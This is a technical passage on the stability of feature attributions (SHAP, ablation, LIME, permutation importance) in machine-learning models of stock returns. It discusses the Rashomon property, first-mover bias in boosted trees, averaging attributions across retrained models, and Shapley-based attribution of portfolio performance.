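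*Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* compares SHAP with ablation, which means removing predictors and retraining the model. The data are 254,854 monthly observations of 3,199 Chinese A-shares (mainland-listed shares that trade in yuan) from 2009 to 2019. The model uses 200 boosted trees with a depth of four and 13 predictors to forecast whether a stock will beat the median return next month. The study trains the model on 60 months of data, tests it on the next month, and then moves the window forward, for 55 test months in all.

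Accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing scores 0.5 and the full model scores 0.5474. The study then removes one of seven groups of predictors at a time and repeats the whole procedure. Adding up the SHAP shares within the same groups gives this comparison:

| Group removed | SHAP share, percent | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
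| Momentum (3, 6 and 12 months) | 27.2 | −0.0032 |
| Turnover | 16.5 | −0.0037 |
| Size | 16.4 | −0.0092 |
| Profitability | 14.7 | −0.0051 |
| Valuation | 10.7 | +0.0009 |
| Volatility | 7.8 | +0.0004 |
| Last month's return | 6.5 | −0.0015 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.54. The study emphasises turnover, which has the highest SHAP share of any single predictor but ranks only third in the ablation. It infers that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, and that nothing in the data can replace size. The contrast is even clearer for momentum, whose three predictors together have by far the largest SHAP share, yet removing all of them reduces accuracy about a third as much as removing size does.

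The losses sum to 0.0214, which also points to substitution because it is less than half of the 0.0474 by which the full model beats guessing. Much of the model's skill therefore seems to rest on information that several groups share, so the other groups can supply it when one is missing.

The evidence for any particular ranking is weaker. Two unrelated rankings of seven groups would have a correlation of at least 0.54 more than 10 percent of the time. The gap between turnover and momentum in the ablation is 0.0005, and the study gives no margin of error for such differences. Its 95 percent interval for the full model's AUC runs from 0.532 to 0.563. The study also leaves out delisted companies. Contrary to its argument, this could affect the rankings if those companies were unusually small or unprofitable.

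SHAP and ablation can also give different results because SHAP measures how much a predictor moves the forecast, while ablation measures how much it improves accuracy. The valuation ratios have a SHAP share of 10.7 percent, but the model is slightly more accurate without them. Other predictors may substitute for them, or the trees may have fitted noise in them. Removing two groups at once would help distinguish these explanations. If turnover and momentum substitute for each other, removing both should reduce accuracy by much more than 0.0069, the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

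### Grouping related predictors

The usual remedy is to assign credit to groups of related predictors rather than to individual ones. In the example with f = x1, the interventional method gives x1 and x2 credits of 1 and 0, while the conditional method gives them 0.55 and 0.45, but both give a momentum group containing the two predictors a total of 1. More generally, the two methods agree if the groups are independent of one another and the values of all predictors in a group are revealed together. Real groups are never fully independent, so grouping reduces the disagreement without removing it.

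López de Prado (2020), in *Machine Learning for Asset Managers*, popularised a version called clustered importance, in which the data determine the groups. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the dependence between every pair of predictors. *Feature Clusters*, the guide to a software implementation, offers correlation or measures from information theory, which can also detect nonlinear relationships.
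2. Choose a number of clusters and put similar predictors in the same one.
3. Shuffle all the predictors in a cluster together and record the loss of accuracy.

In the two-model stack example, shuffling x1 and x2 together means neither can substitute for the other, and the loss rises from 53 to 200 percent. Keeping each stock's pair of values intact also avoids impossible combinations within the cluster, though not between clusters. According to a guide on the trading site MQL5, the correlation matrix needs cleaning first to remove sampling noise and the component common to all predictors.

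Aas and colleagues apply the same idea to Shapley values. They cluster the predictors once, on the training data, so that explanations of different cases use the same groups. They also treat predictors with a strong negative correlation as similar. They then add up the Shapley values in each cluster. In a model of mortgage defaults with 28 predictors in 12 clusters, the explanation could still depend on how the Shapley values were estimated. For one customer, the same cluster raised the predicted risk more than any other under their conditional method and lowered it more than any other under the original Kernel SHAP.

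The alternative is to group predictors by economic meaning, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do with 20 groups when they explain portfolio results. A fund manager can understand "momentum" or "liquidity" more easily than a cluster that happens to combine share price, analyst coverage and trading volume. Economic groups also stay the same when correlations change, but they can separate close substitutes. For example, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list two characteristics described as inventory growth, and put one in an investment group and the other in the profitability group.

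Adding up the Shapley values of the predictors in a group can give a different result from treating the group as a single player. Suppose a forecast is the product of two momentum measures and volatility, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Each predictor's Shapley value is one third, so momentum's values add up to two thirds. If momentum enters as one player, momentum and volatility get one half each. Adding up individual values gives a concept more credit when the data contain more versions of it, which is often what grouping is meant to prevent. Treating groups as players also saves computing time, since 20 groups have about a million possible combinations and 207 separate predictors have about 2 × 10⁶².

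Other remedies change the model, so they don't explain a stack that is already in use. A researcher can keep one predictor from each cluster and drop the rest. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reweights the training data to offset the correlation while a random forest or neural network is learning. This improved importance scores in simulations, but stronger reweighting leaves fewer effective observations, so the user has to trade interpretability against accuracy.

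Grouping hides detail that an investor may need. A group's total does not show whether a forecast depends on six-month or twelve-month momentum, which matters if one of them requires more trading or comes from a vendor whose contract is about to end. Positive and negative contributions within a group can also cancel. Suppose a model's forecast is x1 − x2, where x1 is twelve-month momentum and x2 is six-month momentum. For a stock with x1 = x2 = 1, the interventional values are 1 and −1, so the momentum group gets zero even though the model uses only momentum.

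## Why explanations change when a model is retrained

The attributions so far explain one fitted model, but a fund refits its models as new data arrive, and refitting can change the explanation without changing the accuracy. Suppose again that x1 is twelve-month momentum, x2 is six-month momentum and their correlation is 0.9. The true expected return is (x1 + x2)/2. One training run produces the model 0.95x1 and another produces 0.95x2. Each captures 95 percent of the predictable variation, so if the best possible R² is 0.40 percent, both have an R² of 0.38 percent. Even with decades of returns, a fund could not reliably distinguish the two models by their accuracy. The interventional Shapley values give all the credit to x1 in the first model and all of it to x2 in the second.

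Models that are almost equally accurate can rank the same predictors differently, which researchers call the Rashomon property. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name to models in 2001.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that the Rashomon property limits every ranking of predictors, whatever method produces it. They start from a measure of each predictor's importance in a fitted model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

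- Faithful: if predictor j is more important than predictor k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one predictor above the other in every pair, without ties.

This is not the sense of "complete" in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the Rashomon property holds. Suppose predictor j is more important than predictor k in model f, but less important in model f′. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking must then put j first for f′ as well. But a faithful ranking must put k first for f′, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if k comes first. Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

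The proof assumes nothing about SHAP or about the type of model, so what matters is when the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues derive it from three conditions:

- Swapping the two predictors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, including their relationship with the outcome.
- For every model in the class, the class also contains the version with the two predictors swapped.
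- Training is random and treats the predictors alike.

Exact ties have probability zero, although the argument for this step is informal. Each order of the two predictors then has probability one half, so ranking them from a single model amounts to tossing a coin. Conditional Shapley values do not avoid this problem when the predictors have equal causal effects.

This argument depends less on correlation than the paper's title suggests. Two uncorrelated predictors of equal importance would meet the same three conditions, but a model that drops one of them loses half of its R², so their importance varies little between training runs. When the correlation is 0.9, dropping one reduces R² by only 5 percent, and almost all of the importance can shift from one predictor to the other.

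Real predictors are never perfectly interchangeable. Let Δ be the gap between two predictors' average importance and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. A single model then reverses the average order with a probability of roughly Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 31 percent when Δ/σ is 0.5 and about 2 percent when Δ/σ is 2. In 1,325 pairs of predictors from six datasets, the formula was accurate for ratios above 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted reversals in 40 percent of cases, but they occurred in 18 percent.

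The theorem does not make the explanation of a single model wrong. A fund that wants to know why its current model forecasts 0.65 percent for a stock loses little by giving up stability, because the explanation only has to fit that model. The loss matters much more to someone who treats the ranking as a finding about the market and reports that six-month momentum matters more than twelve-month momentum.

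### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets from general machine-learning collections. The models for each dataset differed only in the random seed, and the researchers compared their SHAP rankings. The flip rate for a pair of predictors is the share of models that rank the two in the opposite order from the majority, so it cannot exceed 50 percent. In 52 of the datasets (68 percent), at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 percent.

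A dataset counts as unstable if it has just one unstable pair of predictors, and a pair counts as unstable if as few as three of the 20 models disagree with the rest. This standard is easy to meet, especially for datasets with more predictors, which have more pairs that could be unstable. Among datasets with fewer than 20 predictors, 35 percent were unstable, compared with 93 percent of the rest. A return model with 94 characteristics therefore almost certainly contains some unstable pairs, but the survey does not show that the leading predictors are among them.

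The financial case studies in the same paper all concern credit. In a Taiwanese dataset on credit-card defaults, the most closely correlated predictors are a customer's bills in successive months, with correlations of up to 0.95. In simulated credit data, income and the ratio of debt to income had a correlation of 0.99 and a flip rate of 8 percent. Income and credit score never flipped, despite a correlation of 0.98, because one was clearly more important than the other. A pair flips often only if the two predictors are both correlated and similarly important.

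The explanation for a single prediction can also change. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on the model.

Real loans from Lending Club gave the opposite result. Three pairs of predictors had correlations of at least 0.5, but none was unstable. For example, the applicant's age was about three times as important as credit history length, although their correlation was 0.86. The data appear to be the same 32,581 loans that Pratama and Tseng used for their stack, whose base models also gave similar SHAP rankings.

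Return predictors are probably more like the Taiwanese bills than the Lending Club data, because many overlapping predictors also have similar predictive power.

### First-mover bias in boosted trees

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces part of the instability to how boosting works. Each tree fits the errors that earlier trees left, so a predictor chosen early can absorb the signal it shares with other predictors.

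The effect is easier to see with simple regressions instead of trees. If the first step uses x1, its coefficient is 0.95, because x1 also captures most of the effect of x2. The remaining error is 0.5x2 − 0.45x1, and the best coefficient on x2 in the second step is only 0.095. The predictor used first gets ten times the weight of the other, although both matter equally. Using x2 first would reverse the weights, and a tiny difference between samples can determine which predictor is used first.

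This arithmetic exaggerates the effect because boosting takes many small steps, and further steps in the regression version would slowly even out the two coefficients. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives an idealised formula for the ratio of the two predictors' importance, 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. In simulations, the ratio of their split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. A ratio of 1.3 can still reverse a ranking when a different predictor is used first.

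To test the mechanism, Caraker and colleagues simulated data with 50 predictors in ten groups of five. They repeated each method 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings:

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
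| Average over models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Average over deliberately varied models | 0.973 | 0.977 |

Caraker and colleagues emphasise the poor result of the very large model, which had as many trees in total as the varied models in the last row. Part of its instability must have a cause other than correlation, because it was also the least stable method at a correlation of zero, where the predictors share no signal, and its forecasts had the largest errors. The first row is better evidence, because an ordinary single model became less stable as correlation rose and the averages did not. Another experiment tracked importance within one group of correlated predictors as the number of trees increased. Importance became steadily more concentrated in a single boosted model but stayed evenly spread in an average of independent ones.

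Other models divide credit arbitrarily in other ways. A lasso can give all the credit to one predictor in a correlated group. A random forest trains its trees independently, so differences in which predictors they use partly average out within a single model. In a neural network, the division of credit can depend on the random starting weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in deep networks and finds that starting weights reduce the stability of explanations the most.

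Explanations of neural networks also tend to be less stable than those of boosted trees. On a medical dataset with 435 pairs of predictors, Caraker and colleagues found flip rates above 10 percent for 87 percent of pairs in neural networks and 37 percent in boosted trees. They explained the networks with Kernel SHAP, which adds sampling noise. To measure that noise, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11 percent of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from retraining. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports a similar gap. On average, two retrained boosted-tree models shared roughly four of their top five predictors, while two retrained networks shared fewer than three.

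Fixing the random seed makes a ranking reproducible, but the ranking is still just as arbitrary. Without random sampling of rows and columns, 50 boosted models trained on the same medical data were identical. When each model was trained on a different 80 percent of the rows, 45 pairs in the ranking became unstable, even though the seed stayed the same. Each refit of a return model on new data has a similar effect.

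### Averaging attributions over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train M models independently and average each predictor's attributions:

φ̄(p) = (1/M) × Σ φ(p, f(i))

Here f(i) is the i-th model. The method is called DASH, for diversified aggregation of SHAP. Its full version also varies the models' settings, discards inaccurate models and selects a diverse subset. Changing only the seed gave the same stability in the simulations above, so the extra steps matter less than training the models independently.

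In the momentum example, suppose each training run produces 0.95x1 or 0.95x2 with equal probability. For a stock with x1 = x2 = 1, a single model gives x1 a credit of either 0.95 or 0. The average credit over M models has an expected value of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.475/√M, which is about 0.1 for 25 models. Averaging makes the credit fairly steady, but the two predictors are still equally likely to rank first, because the top rank goes to whichever one more of the 25 models use.

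The user therefore has to accept ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two predictors' importance by its standard error, and treat the pair as tied if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. The ranking is then stable but leaves tied predictors unordered. A report would describe six-month and twelve-month momentum as interchangeable and give their combined importance.

The headline result, a flip rate below 1 percent with 25 or more models, comes from simulated data. In another simulation in the same paper, flip rates were 3 to 4 percent with 25 models and 16 to 19 percent with one. In the Taiwanese data, the flip rate averaged 4 percent across correlated pairs, but it was still 16 percent for two neighbouring monthly bills.

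The number of models needed depends on how similar the predictors are. Reducing the flip rate to 5 percent takes about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, or 11 when Δ/σ is 0.5 and 120 when it is 0.15. In the medical data, two measures of size with a ratio of about 0.15 had a flip rate of 30 percent with 25 models and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 different models was the same average. The normal approximation gives about 14 percent.

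Retraining at this scale can take a lot of computation when forecasting returns. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) describes a model that ranks about 84 assets and is refitted every month for 109 months. The paper rejects ensembles of five neural networks partly because they would take 545 fits. Fitting 25 models each month would take 2,725. Gu and colleagues refit annually, so 25 versions of each base model would take 750 fits over 30 years.

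### When a stack is steadier than one model

If a fund trades on one model but averages its attributions with those of 25 others, the averages describe the training procedure and may not describe the model it trades on. They also no longer add up to that model's forecast. If the fund trades on the average forecast of the same models and uses one baseline for all of them, the averaged attributions are exactly the attributions of that forecast, because Shapley values are linear.

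An ensemble of 25 neural networks can therefore be harder to read than any one of them and still have steadier attributions, because the arbitrary choices in each network partly cancel. This requires averaging each stock's positive and negative attributions across the networks before taking absolute values. The short procedure in *The Attribution Impossibility* takes each model's absolute SHAP values first and then averages them, which describes the models' typical importance scores instead.

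Many studies of stock returns already average networks trained with different seeds, though not to improve explanations. If the seeds are independent, averaging three networks, as Barendse and Cheng do, reduces the standard deviation of seed-related changes in attribution by 42 percent.

Averaging over models reduces the effect of chance in the data much less than the effect of model choice. Caraker and colleagues trained models on seven simulated samples with seven seeds each and measured how much of the variation in importance came from each source. Compared with the best single model, their average reduced the variation due to model choice by 86 percent and the variation due to the sample by 31 percent. Investors have just one history of returns, so 25 networks trained on it can all learn a pattern that arose by chance.

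A stack does not automatically get these benefits. If the base models' attributions vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the stack's attributions is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 halve the variance, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it by only 32 percent. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which an unrestricted regression can easily produce, multiply it by 2.5. If all the base models are boosted trees trained on the same data with similar settings, their arbitrary choices may also coincide instead of canceling out.

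Refitting the meta-learner can also change explanations by changing its weights. If the weights in the running example change from one half each to 0.8 and 0.2, volatility's credit for the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5 falls from 0.05 to −0.04, although neither base model has changed. A boosted-tree meta-learner can add its own first-mover bias, because its inputs, the base forecasts, are highly correlated.

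A stack that forecasts badly can still have stable attributions. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, used a penalised regression to combine five base models that forecast the volatility of 11 US stocks. The five weights typically summed to less than 0.005, so the stack's forecast was almost constant and far less accurate than a simple regression on past volatility. Every predictor in such a stack has an attribution close to zero each time the stack is refitted.

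### What stays the same in return models

Gu and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. Their importance scores for the eight economy-wide predictors, as percentages of each model's total, differ widely between models:

| Percentage of importance | Elastic net | Boosted trees | Network, 1 layer | Network, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default spread | 42.13 | 22.93 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 33.95 | 12.49 | 28.57 | 26.95 |
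| Treasury-bill rate | 13.29 | 19.49 | 17.18 | 20.99 |
| Market variance | 3.26 | 7.13 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 3.27 | 2.85 | 8.86 | 6.54 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 2.49 | 6.05 | 15.57 | 13.95 |
| Net share issuance | 1.30 | 13.79 | 18.37 | 19.59 |
| Term spread | 0.31 | 15.27 | 10.79 | 10.38 |

The default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, is the most important series in the elastic net and practically irrelevant in the four-layer network, but these two models are not equally accurate. The boosted trees and the one-layer network illustrate the Rashomon property better because their R² is almost the same, yet the default spread accounts for 22.93 percent of the importance in one and 0.09 percent in the other.

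Random seeds are unlikely to explain this difference between the trees and the networks. The default spread's importance is 0.12 percent or less in all five networks, which have one to five layers, and these figures are averages over 30 training samples. Averaging more networks would still give a low figure. The networks may get the same information from other series, or the trees may have fitted a few episodes in which the spread happened to precede large returns. In a stack that combines trees with networks, the spread's importance would depend heavily on the weight given to each model.

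The stock-level rankings in Gu and colleagues agree much better across models. There are exceptions, such as the dividend yield, which is among the top two predictors in both tree models but outside the top 20 in the networks with two and three layers. One likely reason for the better agreement is that each month provides thousands of different values of momentum but only one value of the default spread, which also changes slowly.

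Gu and colleagues also describe the ranks of the most important third of characteristics in every model as remarkably stable over the 30 annual refits. Part of this stability comes from the growing training period, since the last sample adds only one year to the previous 46. But the leading predictors remained important even as the sample grew from 18 years to 47.

A stable ranking of the top few predictors can also hide changes in how many predictors a model uses. The elastic net usually selected fewer than five predictors in the first ten years of the test, and between 20 and 40 after 2000. The boosted trees went from using about 30 characteristics to about 50.

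### Changing markets and pooled explanations

Explanations should change when markets change. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) divides forecast error into three parts: the model's inability to represent the true pattern, the noise in its estimates, and the error from using data from a market that has since changed. A complex model can represent the pattern better but needs a long history to limit the noise, and a long history increases the error from outdated data. The best training window therefore depends on the type of model, and changing the window or the model can change the explanation.

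The models in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) predict which companies will get into financial difficulty, using measures such as how much a company discloses about artificial intelligence. For the same healthy company, the disclosure attributions changed sign when the training window changed. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* cites research on real estate investment trusts, which own property and often trade on exchanges. The importance of the main predictors of their returns and volatility differed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic.

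The main evidence against drift is limited because it comes from a single fitted model. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) split its test period into two halves and found nearly identical SHAP importance in both. If the inputs have a similar distribution in both halves, a fixed model will have similar SHAP values even if the inputs no longer predict anything. Detecting that kind of change requires refitting the model or measuring how each predictor contributes to the model's errors.

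A model refitted on a short window follows the market more closely but is noisier. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) compared training windows for forecasts of daily excess returns. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the forecasts varied more between repeated fits with 16 months of data than with 64 months. The study did not measure attributions, but attributions have to add up to the forecasts, so they must change when the forecasts do.

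Retraining with several random seeds at each date helps separate drift from seed noise. Suppose volatility's share of importance rises from 10 to 14 percent between two annual refits, and that the share has a standard deviation of five percentage points across seeds. If each refit uses a single model, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about seven points, so the seeds could easily produce a four-point rise. If each refit averages 25 models trained with different seeds, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 points, and the seeds alone are unlikely to explain the rise. It could still come from chance in the extra year of returns.

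Many studies instead pool the SHAP values from all their refits into one chart. Lis and colleagues warn that such a chart combines different fitted models and different baselines, so it does not show how any one model responds to a predictor. Their own models changed considerably between fits. In a regression that forecasts the volatility of Johnson & Johnson's shares 22 days ahead, the coefficients on past volatility summed to 0.61 in the first fit and 0.99 in the second.

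The running example shows how pooling can mislead. If the weights on Models A and B are 0.8 and 0.2 in one year and 0.2 and 0.8 in the next, volatility's credit for the same stock rises from −0.04 to 0.14. The pooled average is 0.05, the value for an equally weighted stack that the fund never used. Averaging attributions over seeds at a single date avoids this problem because they explain the average forecast, which the fund can issue. A pooled chart can still summarise a model's history if the values for each refit appear beside it.

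### Disagreement between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

An explanation can also change while the model stays fixed, if someone uses a different explanation method. In Pratama and Tseng's loan stack, SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three inputs. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a similar result for German credit data, where all the SHAP methods had the same top ten predictors and LIME shared only six of them.

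*A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applied LIME to models of bond defaults and averaged the effects over all test cases. The average effect of return on equity was negative in a regression, a random forest and boosted trees, but positive in a decision tree. The tree's positive average is poor evidence that more profitable companies are more likely to default, because positive and negative effects in different cases cancel when averaged, and a small change in either can reverse the sign.

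Permutation importance can be less stable than SHAP when models are retrained. On the medical dataset, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings for 91 percent of pairs of predictors with permutation importance and 41 percent with TreeSHAP. Because 97 percent of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, they conclude that the predictors cause the instability, not the method. That overlap is weak support, since 91 percent would be expected by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence of a common cause.

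Some disagreement between explanations is only sampling noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) changed how finely a model's numerical inputs were grouped and compared the explanations before and after. With five or more groups, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did when the researchers reran LIME on the same inputs. Anyone comparing two LIME explanations of a return forecast should first run LIME twice on the same model and stock to see how much the explanations differ when nothing has changed.

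## Explaining portfolio performance instead of forecasts

An attribution divides a forecast among the predictors without using the return that follows. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, the equally weighted stack forecasts a return of 0.65 percent, of which 0.6 comes from momentum and 0.05 from volatility. These contributions stay the same even if the stock then falls by 4 percent. Averages over thousands of stocks don't use the returns either, so a chart of average SHAP values shows which predictors moved the forecasts, but trading on a predictor that moved them a great deal can still lose money.

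### From a forecast to a profit

A typical fund ranks stocks by their forecast returns, buys those at the top and sells short those at the bottom. The returns on these positions are its gross profit. From this the fund must subtract trading costs, which depend on turnover, the amount it trades to move from one month's positions to the next.

A predictor's influence can grow or disappear at each step. If a high Treasury-bill rate lowers every stock's forecast by the same amount, it receives an attribution in every forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the fund holds the same portfolio. A predictor with a small effect on the forecasts can matter much more to the portfolio if it changes which stocks rank at the top.

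Suppose the market has only four stocks, and the fund buys the one with the highest forecast and shorts the one with the lowest. The forecasts come from the equally weighted stack, and all returns are in percent:

| Stock | m | v | Forecast | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −4 |
| X | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Y | −1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2 |
| Z | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

The fund loses 4 by buying W and gains 2 by shorting Y, for a total of −2. One can divide this loss between the signals by rebuilding the portfolio with fewer of them. With momentum alone, W and X tie for the highest forecast and Y and Z tie for the lowest, so the fund splits each side of the portfolio equally between the tied stocks and earns 0. With volatility alone, it buys X and Z, shorts W and Y, and earns 4. With neither signal, it has no reason to hold any position, so it earns 0.

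Momentum therefore adds 0 if it comes first and −6 if it comes second, an average of −3. Volatility adds 4 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, an average of 1. Momentum lost three points even though it supplied nearly all of the forecast for W, and volatility earned one. The result for a single month is mostly luck, but the same calculation works for decades of returns.

### Dividing the forecast error

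Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, replace the forecast in the Shapley formula with the forecast's error to get the performance-based Shapley value. For every group of predictors, the method computes a forecast and scores it against the actual outcome, using squared error or any other loss function. The predictors' contributions and the loss of the baseline forecast add up to the model's out-of-sample loss.

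For stock W, the calculation needs four forecasts. The last column shows what the errors would be if the stock had risen by 4 percent instead:

| Signals used | Forecast | Squared error, return of −4 | Squared error, return of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Momentum only | 0.50 | 20.25 | 12.25 |
| Volatility only | −0.05 | 15.60 | 16.40 |
| Both | 0.65 | 21.62 | 11.22 |

After the fall, momentum's contribution to the squared error is 5.1 and volatility's is 0.5, so both signals made the forecast worse. After the rise, the contributions are −4.5 and −0.3, so both made it better. The ordinary Shapley values are the same in both cases.

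News mostly determines the result for one stock in one month, so the contributions, like credit for base models, are informative only when averaged over many stocks and months.

Borup and colleagues applied the method to machine-learning forecasts of US inflation that use many predictors. They measured each predictor's importance both by how much it moved the predictions for the training data, across the whole sequence of fitted models, and by how much it changed the out-of-sample loss. The 2022 version of *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* reports important discrepancies between the two measures. The researchers used simulations to examine overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the predictors' volatility as possible causes. They also proposed a model accordance score, which measures how closely the two measures agree in ranking the predictors.

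All three causes can also affect models of stock returns, which have more noise to overfit than models of inflation. But a smaller forecast error does not guarantee a larger profit. Doubling every forecast changes the errors but not the ranking of stocks, so a portfolio based on that ranking stays the same.

### Dividing a Sharpe ratio

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply the same idea to a portfolio's performance. Their measure is the Shapley-based portfolio performance contribution, or SPPC. For a predictor p, the calculation has four steps:

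1. Using the sampling method for ordinary Shapley values, draw a random order of the predictors and forecast every stock's return for each month, first without p and then with it.
2. Build a portfolio from each of the two sets of forecasts and record the returns.
3. Calculate the Sharpe ratio, or another performance measure, for each of the two series of monthly returns, and take the difference.
4. Average the differences over many random orders.

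If M is the performance measure, the contributions satisfy

Σ SPPC(p) = M(portfolio) − M(baseline portfolio)

The researcher has to choose the baseline, which is the portfolio an investor would hold without any predictors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the whole US stock market, weighted by company size.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested the method on US stocks, using 207 company characteristics divided into 20 groups. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, predicted which fifth of the market each stock's return would fall into the following month. The strategy bought the stocks predicted to be in the top fifth and shorted those predicted to be in the bottom fifth, with more money in larger companies and none in the smallest. The researchers retrained the model every month on the previous 13 years of data and tested it on data from 1973 to 2021.

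The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Its average return was 22.58 percent a year, with a volatility of 12.53 percent. The table shows six of the groups. The mean and volatility are annual, in percentage points, and cover the full period:

| | Mean | Volatility | Sharpe ratio, 1973–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 1973–2002 | Sharpe ratio, 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
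| Market (baseline) | 7.44 | 15.86 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Risk | 4.82 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Earnings | 2.50 | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Seasonal momentum | 1.58 | −0.85 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Momentum | 4.50 | 2.34 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Investment | 1.13 | −0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ownership | −0.96 | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Whole strategy | 22.58 | 12.53 | 1.80 | 2.38 | 0.95 |

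Risk, earnings, seasonal momentum and momentum together account for 0.86 of the 1.33 gain in the Sharpe ratio. Seasonal momentum, which uses a stock's returns in the same calendar month of earlier years, adds only about a third as much to the average return as ordinary momentum. It still contributes slightly more to the Sharpe ratio because it lowers volatility, while ordinary momentum raises volatility. An explanation of the forecasts could not show this, because volatility depends on how the positions move together after the fund has bought them.

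The 20 groups raised the Sharpe ratio by 2.08 in the first period but by only 0.18 after 2002, when 11 of them lowered it. In rolling five-year windows, risk and momentum often contributed negatively after the early 2000s, while earnings and seasonal momentum were more consistently positive. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that investors who learned about the patterns from academic research may have caused part of the decline.

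Gu and colleagues found that the leading characteristics in their models stayed much the same over 30 annual refits, from the late 1980s to 2016. The two studies use different models and data, but together they suggest that a predictor can still rank as high in forecast importance after it has stopped making money.

The results after 2002 are too noisy to show whether some contributions were positive or negative. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 19 years of returns has a standard error of roughly 1/√19, or 0.23, which is larger than the total gain of 0.18. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues give no margins of error for the contributions, so the −0.08 for momentum is weak evidence that it hurt performance. Risk's contribution fell from 0.60 to 0.04, a much larger change that is harder to attribute to noise.

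The sign of a predictor's contribution can also depend on the performance measure. Momentum reduced the Sharpe ratio after 2002, but it added about one percentage point a year to the strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that exposure to common factors does not explain. Over the full period, reversal predictors lowered the average return by 1.66 points and raised one version of alpha by 1.46 points. A fund therefore has to choose which measure to explain before it can call a predictor helpful.

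The choice of baseline affects small contributions. The first group in an order replaces the market portfolio with a long-short portfolio built from that group alone. If this portfolio earns nothing, the Sharpe ratio falls by 0.47. Each of the 20 groups comes first in one-twentieth of the orders, so this step alone would lower a worthless group's contribution by 0.47/20, or about 0.02. Several groups have contributions of 0.02 or less, which are too small to interpret without considering the baseline.

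The contributions are also specific to one strategy. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used XGBoost with the same characteristics to forecast the size of each stock's return, instead of which fifth of the market it would fall into, the Sharpe ratio was only 0.71. None of these figures includes trading costs, although the same method could divide up performance after costs.

### Turning off one group at a time

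A cheaper way to measure a group's contribution is to set all its predictors to zero and record how much performance falls. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared this with SPPC for the strategy's alpha under a six-factor model, in percentage points a year:

| Group | SPPC | Turned off alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.34 | 7.94 |
| Momentum | 3.25 | 3.86 |
| Earnings | 2.72 | 3.39 |
| Profitability | 0.61 | 2.28 |
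| R&D | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| Reversal | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| All 20 groups | 19.45 | 27.68 |

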